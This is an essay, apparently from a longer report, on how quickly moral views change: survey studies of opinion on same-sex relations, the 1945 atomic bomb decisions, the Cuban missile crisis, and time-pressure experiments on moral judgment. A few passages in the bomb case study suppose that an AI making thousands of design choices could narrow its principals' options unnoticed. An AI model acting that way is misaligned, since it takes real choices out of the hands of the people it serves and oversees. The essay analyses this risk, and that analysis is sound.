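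In *The Honor Code* (2010), Kwame Anthony Appiah argues that honour and shame often lead people to act on arguments they already accept. Educated Chinese had long known the case against foot-binding. In the 1890s, after a series of military defeats, reformers began to say that the custom made China look ridiculous to foreigners. Families also joined societies whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. This removed the best reason for continuing, the fear that a girl with natural feet would never find a husband. But honour is an unreliable guide, since it also kept gentlemen fighting duels.

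In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue that people extend concern to outsiders when they feel safe and prosperous, and withdraw it when they feel threatened. Germany in 1933, with about six million unemployed, fits this argument well. American support for same-sex marriage rose from 40% to 53% between 2008 and 2011, through the worst recession in decades, which doesn't fit a simple version of the argument. Buchanan and Powell could reply that a recession in a rich country is mild compared with the epidemics and violence they have in mind.

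Most of these causes could have worked together, and five cases are too few to show how much each of at least five possible causes contributed. Opinion surveys can answer a narrower question better.

### Changed minds and new generations

Public opinion can shift because people change their minds, or because older people die and younger people with different views replace them. Researchers call the second process *cohort replacement*, a cohort being the people born in a given period. Suppose that over 15 years, 25 of a town's 100 adults die and 25 young people come of age.

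| Group | Supporters at the start | Supporters at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 75 adults present throughout | 25 | 45 |
| 25 adults who die | 5 | – |
| 25 who come of age | – | 15 |
| Whole town | 30 | 60 |

Support rises from 30% to 60%. Replacement accounts for 10 of the 30 points, because 15 young supporters take the place of 5 older ones. The other 20 points come from people who changed their minds.

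Most surveys question different people each time, so researchers have to estimate the split. A common method fits a line to the answers:

support = a + b × (survey year) + c × (birth year).

The contribution of changed minds is b multiplied by the length of the period, and the contribution of replacement is c multiplied by the rise in the average birth year. Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, applied this to nearly 40,000 answers to the General Social Survey, which asks whether sex between two adults of the same sex is wrong. From 2002 to 2018, changed minds added 21 points to the share who answered "not wrong at all", or 79% of the total rise, and replacement added about 8. (The two parts come to slightly more than the actual rise, because straight lines don't fit opinion perfectly.)

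Kranjac and Wagmiller found that opinion barely moved between 1973 and 1991 because two opposite changes nearly cancelled out. Generational replacement added 4.8 points to tolerance, while people already in the population became less tolerant, which subtracted 4.6. A researcher looking only at the total in 1991 would have seen little sign of the change that followed.

The method can't fully separate the effects of ageing from those of events. A gap between generations can also look like replacement when older people have in fact changed their minds. In the county that Gamble surveyed, grandmothers had bound feet and their granddaughters did not. The girls' elders made that decision, so many of them must have changed their minds.

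Lee and Mutz (2018), in *Changing Attitudes Toward Same-Sex Marriage*, measured change more directly by using a survey that questioned the same 1,378 Americans in 2008, 2014 and 2016. Learning that a friend or relative was gay raised the predicted chance that someone would support full marriage rights by more than 20 points. Going to church less often and gaining more education also made a difference. Together, the measured changes explained only about 4 of the 13 points by which support rose. The Pew Research Center's *Growing Support for Gay Marriage* (2013) attributed much of the rise to the arrival of a large, tolerant young generation, but found that changes of mind mattered as much. In its survey, 14% of all Americans said they had changed their minds and now supported gay marriage. Among those born between 1928 and 1945, support rose from 17% to 31% in ten years.

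People rarely change their minds on this scale. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) examined 183 General Social Survey questions that the same people answered three times, two years apart, to tell lasting changes from passing moods and careless answers. One question was whether a woman pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If those changes had all been passing moods or careless answers, about half of the 257, or 129 people, would have given the new answer again in the third interview, but 147 did. So only about 18 people, fewer than 1% of the sample, showed signs of a lasting change.

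Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of lasting change for 75 of the questions, and no more than 5% of people showed it on any question. All six questions about gay rights were exceptions to the general stability, and Kiley and Vaisey attribute these exceptions to the issue's huge public prominence at the time. Attitudes to legalizing marijuana also shifted a good deal in the same years, but mainly because of replacement.

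These results probably understate how much adults change, because the method misses shifts that move everyone in the same direction, as a broad moral change might. Small changes also add up. If 1% of people permanently changed their minds every two years, up to 10% would have done so after 20 years. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), which uses six longer-running surveys, points to growing evidence that adults do revise their attitudes after major life transitions. But people can't go through such transitions at will, so this kind of change is unlikely to be quick either.

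### What needs calendar time

More thinking power would help most with arguments and evidence. A critic could have pointed out Condorcet's double standard in an afternoon. Thomas Clarkson, one of the founders of the London committee, spent years riding from port to port to collect testimony about the slave trade. Today AI might do much of the equivalent work in days, but people must still be willing to testify and others to listen. Shame can spread as fast as news, but it works only on people who care what the audience thinks.

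Personal contact changed minds about same-sex marriage unusually fast, perhaps because people came out to relatives and old friends who had cared about them for decades. Rosenfeld thinks this helps explain the speed of the change, together with Bill Clinton's promises to gay voters in the 1992 presidential campaign. Between 1991 and 1993, the share of Americans who called gay sex "always wrong" fell from 77% to 66%. Other groups can't count on the same advantage. People who first meet a stranger as a member of a despised group have to overcome their prejudice to become friends, and farmed animals can't argue for better treatment.

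Experiments in living can take years or decades to produce evidence. A plantation that switches to wages has to get through several harvests before anyone knows whether the arrangement works, and nobody can learn how the children of same-sex couples fare as adults until they grow up. Learning from another society's experiment should save time, but it doesn't always lead to change. The French could study women's suffrage in New Zealand from 1893, yet their Senate still rejected it. It is also uncertain whether living under a new law changes minds. Kranjac and Wagmiller found that Americans' attitudes shifted faster after Massachusetts legalized same-sex marriage, but Lee and Mutz found no extra shift among people in the states that had recently legalized it.

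Nothing can speed up generational replacement. From 2002 to 2018, it moved American opinion on same-sex relations by about half a point a year, while people changing their minds moved it by about 1.3 points a year. Through replacement alone, a rise of 44 points would take about 86 years, and longer if people lived longer.

Moral views can therefore change quickly only if people change their minds, and that seems to require a great deal of public attention. Kiley and Vaisey note that attention is limited, so in any one period only a few beliefs can change as quickly as those about gay rights did. Making arguments easier to produce doesn't remove that limit, and might tighten it by giving people more to attend to. If new technology raised ten unfamiliar moral questions in a decade, the public might work through one or two of them at that speed, while its views on the rest changed mainly as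 younger generations replaced older ones.

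## Case study: the atomic bomb decisions of 1945

On 25 April 1945 the new American president, Harry Truman, had his first full briefing on the atomic bomb. An American crew dropped one on Hiroshima 103 days later. A society can't change its moral views in 103 days, but the people involved may not have needed new ones. Many of them already believed that it was wrong to kill civilians deliberately, and some said so while the choice of target was still open. The case therefore tests whether people with a powerful new tool find time to apply the morals they already have. The decision could have been hurried even if the bombings were justified, which historians still debate. Defenders say the bombings ended the war early and spared more lives than they took.

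### How a city became the target

The plan to bomb a city grew out of engineering problems more than strategy, as Malloy argues in *'The Rules of Civilized Warfare'* (2007). When American officials first discussed targets, on 5 May 1943, they favoured a Japanese fleet at Truk, a naval base in the Pacific, because deep water would keep the Japanese from recovering the bomb if it failed to go off. Designers at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that built the bomb, worked on both an underwater version and one that would explode in the air. By early 1944 they had given up the underwater version, which was harder to build and might not have worked well.

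The air-burst bomb did the most damage to light buildings such as houses. A plane also had to drop it from about 30,000 feet to escape the blast, and from that height a crew could reliably hit a city but not a particular factory. By December 1944, the only question about targets left for William Parsons, the naval officer who ran the design work, was which city to hit first.

Malloy finds no conspiracy in this. The designers were under pressure to deliver a usable weapon quickly, and an air-burst bomb was the quickest to make. General Leslie Groves, who headed the Manhattan Project, the secret programme to build the bomb, followed their work closely, but his superiors in Washington asked few questions about targets. The case is very similar to the one in the argument about obedient AI. The people at Los Alamos did what their principal asked, and their technical choices did much to settle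 a moral question that the principal had hardly considered.

### Who objected, and who listened

Most of the dates below come from the declassified documents that Burr (2005) collected in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*. Henry Stimson was Secretary of War, the civilian in charge of the army.

| Date in 1945 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 April | Stimson and Groves brief Truman |
| 27 April to 28 May | The Target Committee, made up of officers and scientists, chooses Kyoto, Hiroshima and Niigata |
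| 31 May and 1 June | The Interim Committee, a group of senior civilian advisers, recommends using the bomb as soon as possible and without warning |
| 11 June | Scientists in Chicago finish the Franck Report, which opposes a surprise attack |
| 16 June | A panel of four leading physicists rejects its proposal |
| July | About 150 Chicago scientists vote on how to use the bomb |
| 16 July | The Trinity test in New Mexico succeeds |
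| 17 July | The physicist Leo Szilard completes a petition to Truman |
| 25 July | Stimson and the army's chief of staff, George Marshall, approve the order to attack |
| 6 and 9 August | American crews bomb Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| 10 August | Truman halts further atomic bombing |

Truman's briefing on the bomb left little room for moral questions. According to Wellerstein's 2025 book *The Most Awful Responsibility*, Groves brought a 23-page report and Stimson a three-page memo, and the meeting lasted at most 45 minutes. Groves recalled that Truman kept interrupting and complained that he didn't like to read papers. Stimson's memo warned that the weapon might one day destroy civilization, but the briefing did not address whether to bomb a city or a military target.

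Stimson raised that subject himself three weeks later, when he told Truman that the rule of sparing civilians should apply "as far as possible" to new weapons. On 29 May Marshall suggested bombing a purely military target first, such as a large naval base. If that failed, he said, the army could name several manufacturing areas and warn people to leave them. Neither man knew that the Target Committee had agreed the day before to aim for the centre of the chosen city. The committee had decided to ignore industrial areas because they were small and on the outskirts.

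Supporters of both approaches attended the Interim Committee's meeting on 31 May. Over lunch the members discussed demonstrating the bomb without killing anyone, but J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, argued that only an attack on real buildings would be enough. Marshall then left for other business and missed the afternoon's debate on targets. Stimson insisted that they could not concentrate on a civilian area, but he also wanted to impress as many Japanese as possible. As a compromise, James Conant, a chemist and the president of Harvard, proposed targeting a vital war plant with many workers and their houses close around it, and Stimson accepted. Malloy found no evidence that Groves, who was in the room, told them that the crews would aim for the middle of the city instead.

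Stimson's position was confused. On 6 June he told Truman that he opposed bombing whole areas of cities because he didn't want the United States to outdo Hitler in atrocities. He added that he feared the air force might leave Japan too badly damaged for the new weapon to show its strength. Truman laughed and said he understood.

The scientists had less success. At the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, a committee under the physicist James Franck argued that a surprise attack would lose the United States the world's trust, start an arms race and hinder agreement on international control. It wanted the government to first demonstrate the bomb to the world in an uninhabited place. Franck took the committee's report to Washington on 12 June, but an aide of Stimson's misled him, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Arthur Compton, the laboratory's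 director, sent Stimson the report with a covering memo, in which he promised that the government's scientific panel would reply within days. Compton sat on that panel with Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence. Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb*, suspects that Compton wrote the memo to weaken the report's effect. On 16 June the panel answered that it could see "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

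In July, at Compton's request, the chemist Farrington Daniels asked the Chicago scientists to choose among five policies. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, counted 150 votes:

| Policy | Votes |
|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective | 23 |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 |
| Give a demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender | 39 |
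| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but do not use it in war | 16 |
| Keep it secret and do not use it in this war | 3 |

Of the 150, 127 (85%) wanted something other than the most effective military use. However, a "military demonstration" could mean an attack on an empty airfield or on a town, so the 69 people who chose it may have had very different things in mind.

The final version of Szilard's petition gathered about 68 signatures. It asked Truman to publish the terms of surrender and give Japan a chance to accept them before he considered using the bomb. Truman never saw it. Groves had it classified and made sure it did not reach him, according to the Boston broadcaster WGBH.

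### Kyoto

Only one moral objection clearly changed the plan before Hiroshima. The Target Committee's first choice was Kyoto, a former capital with more than a million people. The committee favored it for its size and because it thought the inhabitants were intelligent enough to appreciate what the weapon meant. Alex Wellerstein records on his blog Restricted Data that on 15 May the air force received instructions not to bomb Kyoto, Hiroshima and Niigata, so that they would still be intact when the atomic bomb was ready.

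Stimson and Marshall rejected the committee's list on 30 May, and Stimson refused to let Kyoto back on it. Groves kept trying. On 21 July, while Stimson was with Truman at the Potsdam conference near Berlin, Groves had a telegram sent to ask for Kyoto as the first target, and Stimson turned it down the same day. He then secured Truman's support. In his diary Stimson gave a strategic reason, that such a wanton act might make the Japanese so bitter that they would side with the Soviet Union after the war. Truman's journal for the next day is about women and children. (A popular story says that Stimson had spent his honeymoon in Kyoto. He hadn't, as Wellerstein explains in *Henry Stimson didn't go to Kyoto on his honeymoon* (2023).)

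Stimson kept Kyoto off the target list because he had the authority to refuse and kept refusing, not because he had more time than other people. His objection didn't change the policy of bombing cities, and he may not have considered that another city would take Kyoto's place. Nagasaki replaced it on the list, and at least 39,000 people died there immediately.

### Three accounts of what Truman decided

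For decades most Americans knew the story from a magazine article that Stimson published in 1947, with much help from others. In it, the government considers the alternatives carefully and chooses the bomb as the least bad. Some evidence supports this account. Committees met, scientists advised, and on 18 June 1945 Truman reviewed the plans for invading Japan with his military chiefs and heard casualty estimates. Some of Truman's critics also think he made a real choice. Gar Alperovitz, the best known of them, argues that Truman could have let Japan keep its emperor and waited for the Soviet Union to declare war, but chose the bomb instead.

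The historian Barton Bernstein thinks Truman hardly made a decision, because he inherited the assumption that the United States would use the bomb and never questioned it. Robert Norris, Groves's biographer, similarly calls it a decision not to override existing plans. Byers quotes a conversation that supports this view. In March 1945, before Truman became president, an official asked Groves whether anyone was flinching from using the bomb. Groves replied that backing out would make "a complete mess" of everything, including the reputations of those who had authorized the work.

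Conventional bombing may have added to the momentum toward using the atomic bomb. In March 1945 American planes burned much of Tokyo and killed as many as 100,000 people. Rauchway, in *Oppenheimer omnibus*, sees the atomic attacks as the logical outcome of that bombing campaign. Malloy agrees that the campaign made officials more willing to accept another attack on a city, but he points out that Los Alamos had settled on cities as targets before the air force turned to deliberate area bombing.

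Wellerstein thinks Truman didn't understand that Hiroshima was a city (*A "purely military" target?*, 2018). On 25 July Truman wrote in his journal that he had told Stimson to aim at "military objectives and soldiers and sailors" and not at women and children, and that the target would be "a purely military one". Most historians have read this as self-deception or an attempt to look good later, but Wellerstein reads it as a sincere mistake. Stimson had been contrasting Kyoto, as a civilian city, with Hiroshima, as a military target, and Wellerstein suggests that Truman read too much into the contrast.

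Wellerstein also doubts that Truman expected a second bomb so soon. A telegram that reached Potsdam on 24 July listed the first bomb "of tested type" as ready about 6 August and the next about 24 August. It didn't mention that a bomb of another design, which needed no test, would be ready at nearly the same time as the first. In Thomas's *Q&A* (2026), an interview for the American Institute of Physics, Wellerstein adds that he has found no evidence from 1945 that Truman even saw the order to attack. He acknowledges that his reading is an interpretation and says he tries to mark where he makes a leap.

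The best evidence for him is what Truman did next. On 10 August Groves reported that another bomb could be ready within about a week. Marshall wrote on the report that nobody was to drop it without the president's express authority. Truman told his cabinet that he had stopped the atomic bombing because the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible, and that he didn't like killing "all those kids". But a Japanese offer of surrender had reached Washington the same day, which gave him another reason to wait. Four days later, hours before Japan's final surrender, he was again considering a third bomb, according to the British *Washington Embassy Telegram 5599 to Foreign Office, 14 August 1945, Top Secret* (National Security Archive, 2017). So his horror, though probably real, may have wavered.

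Truman was either mistaken or deceiving himself when he wrote the journal entry, and nobody is likely to find out for certain which. In either case, twelve days before Hiroshima, the man with the most authority had a false belief about what his government was doing.

### Too little time or too little say

Objections to the bombing mostly came early enough to be considered, and more time would have done little to help them, which suggests that speed was not the main problem. In September 1944, almost a year before Hiroshima, Parsons complained to Groves about "tender souls" who wanted to set the bomb off in a desert. He thought this would disappoint observers because the explosion would not take place a thousand feet above Times Square. The Franck Report was ready 56 days before the bombing, and the panel took four days to dismiss its main proposal. Groves kept the petition from Truman and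 could have done so for another month. Stimson could have spent all summer considering Conant's proposal to target a war plant without learning that the crews would ignore it.

Much of the hurry was also a choice. The invasion of Japan was not due until 1 November, 87 days after Hiroshima, so Byers thinks there was time to try a demonstration first. Truman and James Byrnes, his Secretary of State, hoped to end the war before the Soviet Union joined it. Delay would also have meant more deaths, since soldiers, prisoners and civilians were dying every day, and Rauchway thinks the alternative to the bomb was probably more firebombing. Officials could have weighed these reasons for haste against the objections, but secrecy and rank meant they seldom had to.

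Still, haste explains some of what happened. Byers notes that when Germany was nearly beaten, few people at Los Alamos asked whether they should go on, as the staff were racing to finish the bombs. The physicist Richard Feynman later said ruefully that in the rush he forgot to think about why he had joined. In Chicago, where the main technical problems were solved and the pace was slower, scientists held seminars on the future of atomic energy and wrote the Franck Report. The two laboratories also had different people and leaders, so pace may not explain all of the difference, but the difference is consistent with busy people reflecting less.

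Nagasaki is the strongest case of action moving faster than reflection. The order of 25 July told commanders in the Pacific to drop further bombs as soon as they were ready, so nobody in Washington had to decide again after Hiroshima. In Tokyo, the army wanted to delay any decision until it knew what had happened to Hiroshima. On 8 August the emperor told his foreign minister that he wanted an early end to the war, and the Supreme War Council was to meet the next day. The Soviet Union declared war before the council met, and the second bomb fell on the 9th. Bernstein and Martin Sherwin argue that tighter control from Washington could have prevented the second attack. Robert Maddox replies that Japanese hardliners would have explained away a single bomb. In either case, the order included no pause for American leaders to consider whether to drop another bomb. Marshall added one on 10 August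 with a single handwritten sentence.

### The Cuban missile crisis

Seventeen years later another group of American officials had more time and used it. On 16 October 1962 President John F. Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba. That day he and most of his advisers expected to bomb the missiles. Over the following days some advisers objected that a surprise attack on a small country would be like Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. The air force also couldn't promise to destroy every missile. By 20 October Kennedy preferred a naval blockade, which he announced two days later. The Soviet Union agreed to remove the missiles on 28 October. The Americans learned only decades later that Soviet troops in Cuba had already had short-range nuclear weapons, which they might have used against an invasion.

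The president's brother Robert, the attorney general, took part in these discussions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* quotes his later account that if they had been forced to decide in 24 hours, they would have taken a very different course, with "far more risks". In the compressed century, the six days from discovery to announcement would shrink to about 14 hours.

Kennedy's remark is good evidence that time mattered, though he was describing a success in which he and his brother had played leading parts. He also leaves out other differences from 1945. The critics of an air strike were in the room with the president, and he had asked them for alternatives. The Soviet Union could retaliate, which made caution easier to argue for. Secrecy even helped, because for six days the public didn't know about the missiles and couldn't demand an attack. Time and access to the president were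 both present in 1962, so we can't tell from the crisis what either would have done alone. Laboratory experiments can at least vary the time and hold the rest constant.

### What the bomb can tell us about AI

The Manhattan Project was slow compared with what people now imagine for AI. More than two years passed between the first discussion of targets and the bombing of Hiroshima. The project also needed close to 150,000 workers at its peak, according to Groves (Groves and Freed, 1963). Most of them didn't know what they were making, so they couldn't object to its use, just as an obedient AI wouldn't.

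The few scientists who did know could object because the project needed their skills. If the government had used AI for the physics, it would have had no scientists like Szilard, whom it kept under surveillance, and none to poll. The argument about friction implies that this would be a serious loss. Yet in 1945 the scientists' protests didn't change the target or the date, while Stimson, who would still have been in charge if obedient AI had done the work, kept Kyoto off the target list. This case supports worrying about what the people in charge know and whom they listen to more than it supports worrying about losing reluctant workers.

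The risk Malloy found at Los Alamos is the most likely to carry over to AI. An AI system that works through thousands of design choices in a week could narrow its principal's options much faster than Parsons did, possibly without anyone noticing until the product was ready. It is unclear how often this would happen, because historians study Hiroshima for its outcome and write less about weapons that officials quietly dropped after a second thought. The United States was also at war, under a new president, with a project so secret that most of Congress knew nothing about it. A company deciding how to use AI in peacetime might have more critics, or competitors might put pressure on it much as the enemy did on Truman.

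### The norm against using nuclear weapons

Americans kept thinking about the bomb after they had used it. In August 1945, 85% told Gallup they approved of the attacks. In 2015, 56% told the Pew Research Center the attacks had been justified. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald traces how governments gradually came to see using nuclear weapons as almost unthinkable. No such norm existed in 1945. In 1953, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles still wanted to break down what he considered a false distinction between nuclear and other weapons. By the Gulf War of 1991, American leaders hardly considered using nuclear weapons. Tannenwald credits much of this change to protest movements and to governments without nuclear weapons, which kept insisting that these weapons were different.

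Fear of retaliation is the obvious rival explanation. Tannenwald replies that the United States also held back against enemies that had no nuclear weapons, as in Vietnam, though fear of those enemies' allies could still have played a part. Wellerstein dates the start of the change earlier and traces it to Truman. In his account, Truman's insistence on deciding personally, from August 1945 through the Korean War, did much to keep the bomb from becoming an ordinary weapon. The norm against use did little to restrain planning. According to Malloy, the first unified American war plan, in 1960, assigned up to ten thermonuclear weapons to a single Soviet city, and estimates of enemy casualties ran as high as 525 million.

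The Chicago scientists, who had failed to stop the attack, helped with the slower work of moral reflection. In December 1945 some of them started the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which still campaigns against nuclear war. Their audience had now seen photographs of Hiroshima and read the survivors' accounts, so it is hard to know how many people argument alone would have persuaded. The world could learn from the bombings because they destroyed two cities rather than hundreds, but by 1960 a mistake with the same technology might have left too few people to learn from it.

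## Experiments on time pressure, deliberation and moral judgment

For more than 50 years, psychologists have run experiments in which they hurry some people, chosen at random, and compare them with the rest. Nobody can rerun the Cuban missile crisis with a 24-hour deadline to make the same comparison. The experiments bear on whether extra time changes people's moral judgments, whether it improves them, and whether it changes what people do. Researchers often conflate these questions, but evidence on one settles little about the others. In most of the experiments, the extra time is only a few seconds or minutes.

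### Seminarians in a hurry

The most famous of these experiments, Darley and Batson's *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (1973), tested conduct. In it, 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary walked to the building next door to record a short talk. An assistant told some of them that they were late, told others to go right over, and told the rest that they had a few minutes to spare. The researchers had placed a man on the route, slumped in a doorway, who coughed twice and groaned as each student passed. Of the students with time to spare, 63% helped in some way, compared with 45% of those told to go right over and 10% of those told they were late.

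The groups were small. The percentages represent five of eight students, ten of 22 and one of ten, so one more helper among the late students would have doubled their rate. Some of the students were on their way to talk about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a priest walks past an injured man. Of these, 53% helped, compared with 29% of those going to talk about jobs for seminary graduates. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only 40 people a test can easily miss a real effect.

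The students' later accounts may matter more than the percentages. Almost all the hurried ones remembered the man and agreed, on reflection, that he might have needed help. Some hadn't seen the scene in the alley as calling for an ethical decision at all. Others seemed to have decided to walk on because somebody was waiting for them, and were anxious about it. People who lack time for a moral question can ask for a delay only if they notice the question, and the designers at Los Alamos, who settled on cities as targets while solving an engineering problem, may never have noticed the moral one.

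### Trolleys and lifeboats

Most research on time and moral judgment uses *sacrificial dilemmas*, short stories in which killing one person would save several. In the footbridge dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five workmen unless a large stranger is pushed off a bridge into its path. Psychologists call approval of the push *utilitarian*, because pushing leaves more people alive, and rejection *deontological*, because pushing breaks a rule against killing. The psychologist Joshua Greene proposed that rejection comes from a fast emotional reaction and approval from slower reasoning that overrides it. If so, hurried or distracted people should approve less often.

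Greene and colleagues tested this in 2008 by having 82 people watch a stream of digits as they read, pressing a key whenever a 5 appeared. The extra mental load didn't change how often they approved of the sacrifice. It slowed their utilitarian answers by about three-quarters of a second but didn't change the speed of their deontological answers. Greene took this as support for his theory, though only the timing matched the prediction.

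Suter and Hertwig (2011), in *Time and moral judgment*, were the first to show that limiting time could change people's answers to moral dilemmas. They gave 33 psychology students in Basel at most eight seconds to answer after reading each story, and made 34 others wait three minutes before answering. In a second experiment with 80 students, they told half to answer quickly and half to take as long as they wanted. The effect appeared only in three "high-conflict" stories, in which someone uses physical force on a victim as the means of saving the others.

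A much larger experiment contradicted the earlier results. In *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues (2016) tested 1,102 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. Half had to answer within 35 seconds, and the other half had to wait at least 35 seconds before answering. The table gives the share of people in both sets of experiments who approved of the sacrifice.

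| Comparison | Dilemma | Hurried | Unhurried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-second limit or 3-minute wait | Three high-conflict stories | 48% | 69% |
| Told to be quick or to deliberate | The same three stories | 50% | 68% |
| 35-second limit or 35-second wait | Footbridge | 25% | 15% |
| | Lifeboat (throw an injured person overboard) | 46% | 51% |
| | Switch (divert the trolley towards one man) | 66% | 59% |
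| | Fumes (divert poison gas towards one patient) | 59% | 55% |

Time pressure made people in the large experiment more willing to push the stranger, the opposite of what Greene's theory predicts. Across all four dilemmas, however, 48.6% of answers given under time pressure and 45.3% of those given without it were utilitarian, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a separate group of 311 Swedish students, mental load also made no overall difference.

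In the four studies that Bago and De Neys (2019) report in *The intuitive greater good*, people gave the first answer that came to mind and then answered again after thinking it over. If reasoning has to correct an emotional first reaction, most people who ended with a utilitarian answer should have started with a deontological one. Quinlan and Cohen (2025) report in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* that about 74% of the pairs of answers in these studies were utilitarian both times, 10% were deontological both times, and 11% moved from deontological to utilitarian. People therefore kept their first answer 84% of the time, and about seven in eight of the final utilitarian answers had been utilitarian from the start.

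*The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* (Rehren, 2024) pooled 68 studies with 14,003 participants. Some used time limits, and others used mental load, tiredness, stress or instructions to think carefully. Rehren measured the effect as the difference between the average answers of the more and less reflective groups, divided by the spread of individual answers. The pooled effect was 0.06, with a plausible range from 0.00 to 0.12. An effect of 0.06 means that a randomly chosen person from the more reflective group would give more utilitarian answers than one from the less reflective group about 52 times in 100, where 50 would mean no effect. The true effect may be smaller, because Rehren found signs that small studies with unwelcome results had gone unpublished.

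An average near zero can hide effects that cancel out, and the results did vary a good deal within studies. *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures* (Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues, 2020) still links reasoning to utilitarian answers, but people who reason a lot may differ from others in many ways besides the time they spend on a question. In *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023), Greene accepts the criticism that these dilemmas don't set a fast process against a slow one, but he still thinks, mainly because of studies of brain damage, that emotion and reasoning lead people toward different answers.

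### Cooperation, honesty and punishment

Games played for money measure what people do rather than what they approve of. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed* (2012), David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak put people in anonymous groups of four. Each player could keep some money or put it in a common pot, which the researchers doubled and divided equally. Each dollar in the pot earned the group two dollars but returned 50 cents to the person who gave it. People who had to decide within ten seconds gave more than people who had to wait ten seconds. Rand proposed that cooperation becomes a habit because it usually benefits people in daily life, and that they need time to see that they would earn more by being selfish in a one-off game.

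In 2017 Samantha Bouwmeester, Peter Verkoeijen and colleagues organized a replication of one of these studies in 21 laboratories. When they compared everyone in the two groups, the hurried players gave 0.4 percentage points less than the others. When they left out people who had missed the time limits, as the 2012 analysis had done, the hurried players gave about 10 points more.

Both results can be right, because about two-thirds of the hurried players had missed the deadline. Suppose that 50 of 100 players would give everything and 50 nothing, regardless of time, and that generous people decide faster. If 34 players met the deadline, 22 of them might be generous, so the average gift among those 34 would be 65% of the money, compared with 50% among all 100. Time pressure would appear to increase giving even though it hadn't changed anyone's choice. Tinghög and colleagues also found no effect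 when people chose between keeping money and giving it to a charity. People chose the charity 44.1% of the time under time pressure and 46.3% without it.

Research on honesty has followed a similar course. Shaul Shalvi, Ori Eldar and Yoella Bereby-Meyer (2012), in *Honesty Requires Time (and Lack of Justifications)*, had people roll a die in private and paid them according to the number they reported. In two experiments with 72 people each, those under time pressure reported higher numbers. Bruno Verschuere and colleagues repeated the second experiment in 2020, first with 428 people and then with 297, and found no effect either time. But Nils Köbis and colleagues' meta-analysis of 73 studies of lying, *Intuitive Honesty Versus Dishonesty* (2019), found that more people lied when they relied on intuition if the victim was abstract, such as the experimenter's budget. When the lie would cost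 a particular person money, intuition made no clear difference. If that finding holds up, it is worrying for large organizations, whose decisions mostly affect people the decision-makers never meet.

Punishment may be more sensitive to haste. In the first experiment in *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment* (2024), people played a game in which each of two partners could cooperate or cheat, and could then pay to punish the other. Under time pressure, cooperators punished cheats less often. Players also punished cooperative partners more often and became more inclined to punish regardless of what the partner had done. The hurried players were therefore worse at directing punishment at cheats, which is a more specific failing than selfishness.

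### Better by what standard

Even a large, reliable effect of time on the trolley answers would not show that time improves them. De Neys (2020), in *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy*, criticizes the assumption that a judgment is correct because slow thinking produced it. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether it is right to push the stranger, so anyone who counts the utilitarian answer as progress has already taken a side. The labels themselves are also doubtful. Quinlan and Cohen describe a study in which five professional philosophers judged that fewer than half of the standard dilemmas involved a choice between a utilitarian and a deontological option.

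Getting the facts right is one standard that doesn't depend on taking sides. To check that their time limits worked, Tinghög and colleagues asked other people to imagine winning money by drawing a coloured jellybean from one of two bowls. The large bowl had more coloured beans, but the small one gave better odds. Of those who had to answer within seven seconds, 33.8% chose the wrong bowl, compared with 18.3% of those who had to wait 20 seconds. The extra seconds clearly helped with this calculation, and many moral decisions rest on calculations like it.

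Another standard is consistency, since whether a policy is right shouldn't depend on whether it's described as saving 200 people out of 600 or as letting 400 die. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that both such wording and the order in which trolley problems were presented swayed professional philosophers as much as other academics. Making people wait and consider other ways of describing the case didn't reduce either effect. The study had 2,686 participants, by far the most in Rehren's collection.

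A third approach is to test whether good arguments persuade people more than bad ones do. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt has argued that people mostly judge by intuition and find reasons afterwards. If so, more time would only help them find better justifications for the same judgments. Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Greene tested this in *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2012), using Haidt's well-known story of a brother and sister who have sex once, in secret and with contraception. Some people read a weak defence of the pair, that such acts put more love into the world. Others read a stronger one, that disgust at incest evolved to prevent unhealthy children and so is no guide when the pair cannot conceive. When people answered immediately, the two arguments worked about equally well. After two minutes of thought, people who had read the stronger argument were more accepting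 of the pair than those who had read the weak one.

This is only one experiment, and many readers will think the change was for the worse. But it shows a plausible way time could help. The extra two minutes mattered because people had something new to think about, whereas people waiting to answer a trolley problem had no new argument or fact to consider.

### A class and a weekend

Judgments can also change without changing behaviour. Quinlan and Cohen discuss an experiment in which people had 20 seconds to decide whether to divert an electric shock from five mice to one. Of those who faced real mice, 16% left the shock aimed at the five, compared with 34% of those who only read about the choice. People's answers to earlier questionnaires about moral dilemmas didn't predict what they did with the real mice.

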